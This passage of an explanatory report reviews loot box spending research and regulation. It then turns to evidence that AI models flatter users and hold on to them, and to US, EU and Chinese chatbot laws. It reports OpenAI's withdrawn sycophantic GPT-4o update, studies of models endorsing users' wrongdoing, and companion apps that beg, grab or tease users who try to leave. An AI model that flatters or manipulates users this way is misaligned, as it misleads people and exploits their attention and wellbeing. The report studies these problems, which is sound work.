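Spending is also highly concentrated. In the Chinese game where the top 1% of spenders produced 26.3% of loot box revenue, Xiao and colleagues note that the top 10% produced most of it. On average, a spender in the top 1% paid about 35 times as much as one in the other 99%. This figure comes from purchase records rather than players' memories.

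The economists Andrey Simonov and Tomomichi Amano found that spending was even more concentrated in a mobile puzzle game with 2.5 million players. About 1.5% of players brought in 90% of the revenue, spending roughly 590 times as much per person as everyone else. The figures for the two games are not directly comparable, because those for the puzzle game include players who pay nothing. Columbia Business School, where Simonov works, says the researchers tried to separate two reasons for opening loot boxes: to get something useful in the game, and for the opening itself, which may include compulsive behaviour.

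High spending alone does not prove harm, but Xiao cites research showing that people with lower incomes spend a larger share of their earnings on loot boxes. Children interviewed in another study enjoyed the excitement of opening them but sometimes felt anger, regret and shame afterwards.

Surveys of mental health have had mixed results. Some have found slightly more distress among people who spend more on loot boxes, others have found no link, and one in China found that buyers had better wellbeing. A survey of 1,495 buyers, *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1*, linked "risky" use with more distress and lower wellbeing. But its measure of risk covers more than spending. The best-known index of risky use, for example, includes a question about whether players feel compelled to open another box. People who answer yes are already reporting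 a problem, so it is not surprising that they are also less happy.

### What did players do when they saw the odds?

The most common rule made specifically for loot boxes requires companies to publish the odds, and it seems to have changed spending only a little. In the survey of 879 Chinese players, more than four in five loot box buyers had seen published odds, but only about one in five of those said they had spent less as a result. The survey relied on players' own accounts and had no comparison group. The overall effect on spending also depends on who cut back, since one heavy spender can affect the total more than many small ones.

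Poor presentation may be part of the reason. When Xiao and colleagues checked Chinese games in 2020, nearly all published their odds, but only 5.5% of those with loot boxes showed them automatically on the purchase page. One game had 433 different types of loot box, which a player could hardly compare even with accurate odds.

Even well-presented odds may not be enough to reduce spending. In experiments by Cordes and colleagues, hiding some of the odds and showing selected results led gamers to overestimate their chances of winning the top prize and to offer more money for a loot box. Fuller information lowered the gamers' estimates, but the amount they were willing to pay fell only slightly, and the drop was not statistically significant.

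Xiao and Newall (2022), in *Probability disclosures are not enough*, recommend simplifying loot boxes. They would limit how many boxes a game has and how many prizes a box holds, and make every prize equally likely. They also suggest boxes that run out, like Japan's box gacha. If such a box holds 100 prizes and each draw costs $2.50, a player who wants one particular prize will pay about $126 on average and never more than $250. An ordinary loot box with a 1% chance per draw has no such limit.

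### Has anyone measured the effect of a ban?

Xiao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no research had evaluated the effects of any loot box rule. Since then, researchers have measured whether companies obey the rules, but there appears to be no published study that compares players' spending or gambling problems before and after a legal ban, a new age rating or a compulsory spending limit. Compliance rates can't establish whether a rule helped players, because every company could publish its odds without anyone spending less.

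The closest substitute is a change a company made on its own. Zendle's *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* compared players' spending before and after Blizzard removed loot boxes from its battle game *Heroes of the Storm*. Problem gamblers spent significantly less afterwards. If they simply overspent on everything, they might have switched to fixed-price items. The finding suggests that removing loot boxes can protect the people most at risk, but in some of the analyses it disappeared once Zendle corrected for the number of tests. The study also covered spending in only one game, and players could have spent the money in another.

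A recent attempt to help players directly has a similar limitation. In *A Wise Intervention for Adolescents Who Purchase Loot Boxes (WISEBOx)*, González-Cabrera, Caba-Machado and colleagues (2026) tried a psychological programme with 38 adolescents who had bought loot boxes. Fewer reported buying them at a one-month follow-up than in the year before the programme, but there was no control group. A teenager who buys loot boxes twice a year would probably have none to report in a given month even without the programme.

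Belgium would have been a good place to study a ban, because EA stopped selling *FIFA* points there but not in the Netherlands. With the company's records, researchers could have checked whether total spending fell among Belgian players compared with Dutch players, and whether the heaviest spenders moved to other games. Grosemans and colleagues found that 75% of the Belgian adolescents they studied used loot boxes or other gambling-like features more than three years after the regulator declared paid loot boxes illegal. But without a figure from before 2018, nobody can tell whether the ban lowered that share.

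### Should governments wait for proof?

British MPs argued in 2019 that governments should not wait for proof that loot boxes cause harm before acting. They relied on the precautionary principle, a public health rule that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify inaction when the risk is high, and they thought it applied especially to children. Most countries ban children from gambling even though most children who placed a bet would come to no harm, so a government that waits for proof about loot boxes is treating loot boxes more leniently than gambling.

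Zendle and Cairns argue that loot boxes are a concern under either explanation. If they cause gambling problems, they are harmful, and if they attract people who already have gambling problems, companies are making money from people in trouble. Licensed casinos have duties towards such customers, but game companies generally have none. This is a good reason to protect heavy spenders, but a weaker reason to keep loot boxes away from everyone.

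Xiao adds that the industry cannot fairly complain about weak evidence, because it has withheld the data that would improve it. That is a fair response to the companies, but players, who did not withhold any data, also have an interest in the outcome.

Those who want to wait can point out that earlier generations had similar worries about radio and television. A correlation that accounts for 7% of the variation is a weak basis for restricting something that many people enjoy. In online discussions, some players objected to losing loot boxes because of what one called "a tiny minority" without self-control. Others feared that companies would replace loot boxes with something worse. The precautionary principle does not help much with choosing a rule, because it can support anything from a warning label to a ban.

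How much evidence a government needs for a rule should depend on how much harm the rule would do if the fears behind it proved wrong. Publishing the odds takes nothing away from players, so modest evidence is enough, though the benefit may be modest too. A ban takes a legal product away from adults and needs stronger evidence. Spending caps, which Columbia Business School presents as a possible solution, fall in between. In the puzzle game Simonov and Amano studied, a cap could leave more than 98% of players unaffected, but it would threaten much of the company's revenue, because 90% of it came from the few players the cap would restrict.

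## What is the evidence that assistants flatter users and hold on to them?

Experiments have shown that assistants take the user's side far more often than people do, and that people keep chatting when an assistant answers their goodbye with a plea or a teaser. It is much less clear whether users end up worse off. Longer use, preference and harm need separate evidence, because people may use an assistant for longer without liking it more, and may like one that gives them bad advice.

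### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

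OpenAI considered whether ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had contributed to the sycophancy, along with changes to training such as the new use of users' ratings. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

OpenAI's checks before the release had missed the problem. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but no test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

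OpenAI already had a written rule discouraging sycophancy in its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted. The rule had little effect because nobody was measuring whether the model followed it.

OpenAI's account is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company. But OpenAI gives no figure for how sycophantic the model became, and calls its explanation of the causes an early assessment. The account is better evidence that users can like a sycophantic model in a short trial than that the model harmed them.

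### More agreeable than people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) is the most thorough comparison of assistants with people. It tested whether models approve of what users have done or plan to do. Earlier research, including work by Sharma and colleagues in 2023, had mostly tested whether models agree with false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. The researchers in the 2026 study put three sets of questions to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, and used another AI model to classify the answers.

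The first set contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. Human advisers approved of the person's action in 39% of cases, while the models approved in about 87% on average, a difference of 48 percentage points. The difference ranged from 38 points for the least approving model to 55 for the most approving, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

The second set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. One person, for example, had hung rubbish on a tree in a park. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had ruled against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature, and the models approved of the acts 47% of the time.

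The paper's headline claim is that models affirm users "49% more often" than humans do. This figure seems to be the average difference in percentage points across the three results, but readers could easily mistake it for a relative increase. On the advice questions, models approved more than twice as often as humans (87% versus 39%).

The percentages also leave out answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice answers clearly did one or the other. If 87% of those were approving, the model openly endorsed the user in about a quarter of all its answers. The human figure for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers selected posts on which the forum had ruled against the writer, so some readers may still have sympathised. The researchers got similar results when they used other people's judgments as the baseline.

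All 11 models were from roughly GPT-4o's generation, and companies have released several generations since. The study is strong evidence that sycophancy was common across the industry, but it doesn't show how common sycophancy is in the assistants people use now.

### What agreement does to the user

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with an assistant over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers had set the assistant to either approve or disapprove, and the approving version was about as agreeable as commercial models.

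After the live chat, people who had talked to the approving assistant rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

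Participants nevertheless preferred the approving replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. Many described the approving assistant as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence on them, which suggests that a label may not solve the problem.

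The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral assistant, so part of the gap may come from people who felt worse about themselves after criticism. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants tended to read them as approval. In the live chats, nobody had judged who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study measured intentions immediately after one conversation and did not follow anyone to find out whether a friendship ended.

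### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, researchers led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School said goodbye 1,200 times to six popular companion apps. Although the abstract refers to "real farewells", GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation. After four exchanges it sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers checked whether the reply used any of six manipulative tactics. The results for 200 goodbyes per app were:

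| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The published average of 37.4% covers only the first five apps. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let people leave. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may be possessive because their creators wrote them that way. Users who choose a possessive character may enjoy being told to stay, and the audit could not distinguish them from users who wanted to leave.

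The tactic can also appear only when a user says goodbye. In logs from Flourish and two chatbots outside the audit, users did so in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, though the share was above half for some of the longest conversations. If those overall rates applied to the five apps, a manipulative reply to a goodbye would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The audit did not cover retention tactics used earlier in a conversation.

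To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
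|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies prolonged the chat. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is close to the increase in the number of messages. Measured by time, the most effective reply kept people chatting about six times as long, an extra 82 seconds.

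Longer use did not mean that people were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, hinting that the chatbot had more to say raised curiosity but not enjoyment, and it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. These participants had only just started using the chatbot, so the results are weak evidence about people who have talked to the same companion every night for a year.

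The hint was the most effective tactic, but unlike begging and grabbing, it did not make people significantly more likely to say they would quit. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulative replies would therefore catch begging and grabbing but could miss the hint.

### Wanting more of something less enjoyable

General-purpose assistants have become friendlier too. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Another AI model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings or showing a personal interest in the user. The average score rose by almost one point a year.

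Friendliness is not necessarily a retention tactic. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) cites a finding that GPT-5 suggested a follow-up in 99% of cases when users reported mental distress. This might keep a distressed person talking to a machine, but a good listener would probably also offer to keep talking.

Kirk and her colleagues then tested how this friendliness affects people. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions ranging from cold to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

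At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. Moderately warm versions were the most popular, and people did not find warm versions any more helpful than cold ones. Yet users of warm versions reported about six points more sadness on average when conversations ended, and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which a person can come to want something more while liking it less.

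The participants were not addicted, though the comparison is suggestive. They followed a schedule set by the researchers, and their sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Four weeks of use did not discernibly benefit their mental or social health.

The trial also shows a problem with training assistants on first impressions. A company that compares warm and cold versions after one conversation will overestimate how much people will like the warm one a month later.

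### Do users end up lonelier?

The best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness is a joint project of OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly varied whether participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

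In the revised results, none of these variations had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial could not test whether having one is better or worse than having none.

In a smaller trial that did include such a comparison, 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. With so few people, the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction, but its results weaken the argument that companions are addictive by nature.

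Year-long studies have found some signs of harm, but none randomly assigned people to use a chatbot. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries every four months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. People who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more for company or advice, and people who increased their use went on to feel more isolated. The second result depended on a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, loneliness still predicted chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted loneliness.

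For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, users who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and users who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The researchers suggest that chatbots may be displacing human company. But they measured chatbot use and time with others in the same survey, so it is also possible that people who had lost touch with friends turned to chatbots.

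The link through time with other people was also very small. If the researchers had scored wellbeing like an IQ test, about two-thirds of people would fall between 85 and 115. Someone who used chatbots more intensively than about 84% of users would score roughly a third of a point lower than an average user through this link alone. Adding the remaining link between chatbot use and wellbeing, which was not statistically significant, would bring the difference to just over one point.

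An average can hide larger effects on some people. Another Stanford study, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), found lower wellbeing among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions. Trials of this size also cannot reliably detect rare disasters. If an assistant seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people would probably miss it, while a service with 500 million users would harm 50,000 people. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Goutbeek counts at least seven more lawsuits against the company over suicides. These are allegations, and lawsuits cannot establish how often such harm occurs.

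### The benefits are real too

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a series of studies by De Freitas and others, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person did. De Freitas also led the research on manipulative goodbyes. The two results are compatible, because a conversation can comfort someone who wanted it and still continue after that person has tried to leave.

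In clinical trials, therapy chatbots reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders more than being on a waiting list did, according to Goutbeek. This is a fair comparison for patients who would otherwise get no treatment, but it doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a therapist. Some users of ordinary companion chatbots say that they rehearse difficult conversations with them, or that their companion encourages them to see other people.

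AI companions may comfort users only briefly, or may comfort them while harming other parts of their lives. Researchers at Aalto University studied Replika users' Reddit posts and interviewed 18 people who used companions. Interviewees often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a break-up. But Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes a similar trade-off in other research.

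Whether an AI companion helps or harms a user probably depends on what it replaces. A widower who talks to one instead of watching television alone may benefit, while a student who talks to one instead of going out with friends may be worse off. A rule that halved everyone's use would treat both the same way.

### Do providers profit from it?

A company has the most reason to prolong conversations if it earns more the longer they last. With a flat subscription, each extra reply slightly reduces the company's profit for that month, because it has to pay for the computing power.

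Attachment can still earn companies money by keeping people subscribed. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, users who had grown fond of the old one protested, and Goutbeek notes that the company brought it back within days. Replika also reversed its removal of erotic roleplay after users reacted as if they had lost a partner. A rival that offered these users a better model at the same price might still fail to win them over.

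Usage limits can make long conversations more profitable. Suppose a companion app gives free users 30 messages a day and sells more. If the companion hints at a secret in the thirtieth message, the user has to pay to hear it, much as a *Genshin Impact* player who runs out of free currency gets a prompt to buy more. If the limit applies to paying users and the company sells nothing beyond it, the company has reason to discourage idle chat to save computing power.

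In-app purchases are the closest match to loot boxes, because spending on them has no fixed limit. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions a woman who discovered her husband had spent $10,000 on purchases for a virtual girlfriend. One case does not establish that companion apps depend on a few heavy spenders the way some games do.

Advertising gives companies a direct incentive to hold users' attention. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would show adverts to people who use ChatGPT for free, and it has promised to label them and keep them separate from the assistant's answers. Even if it keeps that promise, longer conversations leave room for more adverts, and users who share intimate details reveal more about what they might buy. An extra 82 seconds from one user who is saying goodbye is worth almost nothing, but the same delay across a million goodbyes would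 add nearly 23,000 hours of attention.

Goutbeek warns that advertising could degrade assistants as it degraded social media. He notes that the average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day on the service, which he says is nearly eight times the average ChatGPT session. That comparison overstates the difference, because it sets a whole day's use against a single session.

The audit of companion apps gives only weak support to the idea that adverts explain why some apps use manipulative goodbyes more than others. When the researchers tested them, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried adverts, while Replika and Character.ai did not. PolyBuzz and Talkie had by far the highest rates of manipulative goodbyes, but Chai had the lowest of these five. Flourish, which had none, was the only app that sold no premium extras. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of the business model from that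 of their other differences.

Manipulation can also cost a company money. People who read the begging and grabbing replies were more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, even though its early tests had suggested that users liked it. These losses depend on users noticing the manipulation, and users often mistake flattery for honesty and a teaser for friendliness.

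No published study appears to link a provider's revenue to sycophancy or retention tactics. Providers could run one, since they already compare versions of their models on small groups of users. They would need to record how many people in each group renewed their subscriptions, how much they spent and how many adverts they saw, then ask the same people months later how they were doing.

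## Which laws and proposals already address these behaviours in assistants?

Few laws deal directly with assistants that flatter users or try to keep them talking, and most of those that do protect only minors. Oregon and Washington passed such laws in 2026. California nearly did so in 2025, but legislators removed the relevant clause, which resembled a rule for slot machines, before the final vote. The EU already bans some manipulative AI, and the European Commission has proposed two laws that would go much further.

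| Law or proposal | Rule closest to flattery or retention | Whom that rule protects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Reminders to take a break | Known minors | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's companion law | Reminders that the companion is not human | All users | In force since November 2025 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | No rewards or affirmations meant to prolong use | Users the company has reason to think are minors | Takes effect in January 2027 |
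| Washington HB 2225 | No "manipulative engagement techniques" | Known minors, and users of chatbots aimed at minors | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulation that causes significant harm | Everyone | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | No design likely to create emotional dependencies | Minors | Proposed in September 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | No manipulative interfaces, and an off switch for addictive features | Everyone | Proposed in November 2026 |

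### A slot machine rule for chatbots

California senators Padilla and Becker introduced SB 243 in January 2025. The 28 March version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) required companies that offer companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to stop the chatbots from rewarding users "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" and from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Both rules covered adults as well as children.

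The ban on unpredictable rewards describes the variable-ratio schedule used in slot machines and loot boxes. An early briefing for California legislators used the psychological term "variable reinforcement schedule".

The ban would have been easy to apply to some designs. Suppose a companion app sends the user a new picture of the character after a random number of messages, sometimes five and sometimes forty. That is a loot box on which the user spends time rather than money. Ordinary conversation is harder to judge. A companion might tell a user twice in an evening that he is funny, at moments he cannot predict. If a compliment counts as a reward, almost every friendly chatbot would break the rule, but one that praised every message would not, because its rewards would be predictable.

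The ban on encouraging use would have applied to the assistant that constantly flatters users, if the flattery kept them talking. But it could also have applied to a language tutor that advises a student to practise every day.

The Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 5, and the clause was still in it on 3 July, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a briefing for the Assembly. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected mainly to other parts of the bill. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the clause, partly on free speech grounds, and doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting what adults could use.

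Amendments of 4 September removed the reward clause, along with independent audits and the three-hourly reminders for adults. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) says the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill, but gives no reason for dropping the clause. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support and called the remaining bill "little more than value signaling". The four changes it singled out did not include the loss of the reward clause. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October.

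### What California enacted instead

The final text published by the California Legislature defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and video game characters that talk only about the game. TechNet complained that the definition still included general-purpose assistants, and asked whether a practice job interview would count as meeting a social need. An assistant such as ChatGPT probably falls under the law, because many people use it for company as well as work.

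Operators must now:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might think it was;
- maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from those minors;
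- report the number of crisis referrals to the state every year, starting in July 2027.

None of these duties concerns flattery, and only the break reminder concerns long use. Most users would stop before the reminder was due, since the Assembly's briefing put the average Character.AI user's time at around two hours a day. De Freitas and his colleagues recorded chatbots using manipulative messages to keep users from leaving after only four exchanges, and a chatbot could do the same to a teenager without breaching SB 243.

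The duty also depends on the operator knowing the user's age, and an operator that never asks may never know it. The Tech Oversight Project warned in its letter, which the California Legislature quoted in a later briefing, that companies can easily ignore such a condition.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. TechNet feared lawsuits over trivial faults, such as a glitch that delays a reminder. The injury requirement partly addresses this concern, because a child who missed one reminder would have to show that missing it caused harm. But it will also make the reminders hard for users to enforce.

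California added a second chatbot law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires safety plans (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the operator must alert the child's parents. The law is named after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents sued OpenAI, and OpenAI supported it. A time limit is easier to apply than the clause California dropped, because nobody has to decide whether a compliment is a reward. But it treats time spent rehearsing a difficult conversation the same as time spent trying to say goodbye to the chatbot.

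New York acted before California, and its law on AI companions has applied since November 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes the law's transparency and safety provisions as similar to those of SB 243. Operators must remind users of any age that they are not talking to a human and have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. New York does not ban any particular way of keeping users in a conversation.

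### Oregon and Washington name the tactics

State legislators proposed 78 chatbot bills in 27 states in 2026, according to JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546*. Oregon's bill passed almost unanimously, and the governor signed it on 31 March. It includes an improved version of the clause California abandoned, but the clause covers only users whom the operator has reason to believe are minors.

The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a companion from delivering "a system of rewards or affirmations", whether "on a variable schedule or otherwise". The words "or otherwise" close the gap in California's version, because constant praise can also break the rule. The word "affirmations" makes clear that a reward can be a kind remark, not just a badge or a picture.

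Oregon also narrowed the rule to cover rewards only if their purpose is to reinforce the user's behaviour or maximise the time spent with the companion. This protects the language tutor, whose purpose is to teach. It may also protect a company whose model learned to flatter during training without anyone intending it. A court might infer a purpose if the company had compared two versions, seen that one flattered more and held users longer, and released that one. A teenager's lawyer would need the company's test records to prove this.

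The Oregon law also covers what an AI companion generates when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete an account. In an official summary, the Oregon Legislature describes the whole group of rules as a ban on using rewards, emotional manipulation or misrepresentation to prolong engagement or mislead users.

Washington's law goes into more detail. As it passed the House, the Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists eight manipulative engagement techniques that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent:

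- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship;
- excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use";
- imitating a romantic relationship;
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to leave, cut down or delete an account;
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot;
- encouraging minors to keep secrets from parents or other trusted adults;
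- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often;
- asking for gifts or purchases as a condition of keeping up the relationship.

The law applies if the operator knows that the user is a minor, or if the chatbot is directed at minors. A company whose chatbot is directed at minors therefore cannot avoid the law by not asking users their age. Operators must also remind minors every hour that they are talking to a machine.

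The list covers much of what researchers have found companion apps doing. California's briefing mentions chatbots that send "I miss you" to users who have gone quiet, which would count as prompting them to return. A companion that begs a girl not to log off is simulating distress. The list less clearly covers the tactic that kept people longest in De Freitas's experiment, where the companion hints that it has more to say. The hint arouses curiosity and shows no distress, so a lawyer would have to argue that it discourages breaks.

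Among these state laws, Washington's rule on excessive praise comes closest to addressing sycophancy, but it covers only part of the problem. A chatbot may agree with a fifteen-year-old that she was right to stop speaking to her best friend without praising her at all. That is bad advice, but the law's list does not mention agreement. The rule also would not help an adult who puts his savings into an unviable café after an assistant admired the plan.

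Both states softened their bills. As introduced, the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546* provided that an operator "may not cause" a companion to use the tactics, and the Washington Legislature's *HB 2225* prohibited them outright. Both now require only reasonable measures. A good argument for the change is that a company cannot predict every reply its model will give, so a flat ban would make it liable for one bad sentence in a million conversations. But a user now has to show that the company's precautions were inadequate, not just that the chatbot guilt-tripped her.

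Individuals can sue in both states. In Oregon they can claim $1,000 per violation, according to Daily Tidings' *Oregon Cracks Down on AI Chatbots With New Mental Health Safety Rules*. In Washington a violation counts as an unfair practice under the state's general consumer protection law. Some business groups asked Washington's governor to veto part of the bill and leave enforcement to state officials. Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) quotes their argument that private lawsuits "may create uncertainty" for companies trying to comply. The objection is reasonable, since judges may disagree about how much praise is excessive. But private lawsuits do not depend on a regulator's budget, and Belgium's regulator lacked the money to enforce the country's loot box ban.

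### Rules that also protect adults

In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft forbids providers to make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a design goal, among others. A provider must interrupt anyone who has used the service for more than two hours without a break, and must not obstruct users who want to leave. The rule on leaving is simpler than Washington's, because an official would only have to decide whether the chatbot had got in the user's way, not whether it had simulated guilt or aroused curiosity. But a teaser does not physically stop anyone from leaving, and a provider could say that the user was free to ignore it.

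Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort a person's behaviour. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The café owner would find it hard to use this ban. An authority would have to establish that:

1. the assistant used a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique;
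2. the technique appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision;
3. he made a decision that he would not otherwise have made;
4. the decision caused him significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The loss of his savings would probably satisfy the last condition. The first is the hardest to meet, because flattery can come from training that nobody meant to be manipulative. For most retention tactics, the difficulty is showing significant harm. The most effective goodbye in the experiment took 82 seconds of the average user's time. Nobody would call that significant, although the total over years of such goodbyes might be.

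Article 5 also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A fourteen-year-old is vulnerable by age, but loneliness is not listed, so a widower who talks to an AI companion every night might have to argue that his isolation is a social situation. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the legislators were not thinking of people who form relationships with chatbots.

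### The KIDS Act and emotional dependency

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Article 14 applies to AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

The wording makes this broader than the American laws in two ways. General chatbots face the same duties as companions, so a company could not avoid those duties by calling its product an assistant. The rule also covers anything likely to create dependency, so an authority would not have to show that a particular child had become dependent or that the company had intended it.

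The proposal would also require providers to assess the risks before releasing a product and to keep monitoring them afterwards, although micro and small companies would be exempt from the monitoring. A social network, video platform or game that includes a chatbot could not switch it on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

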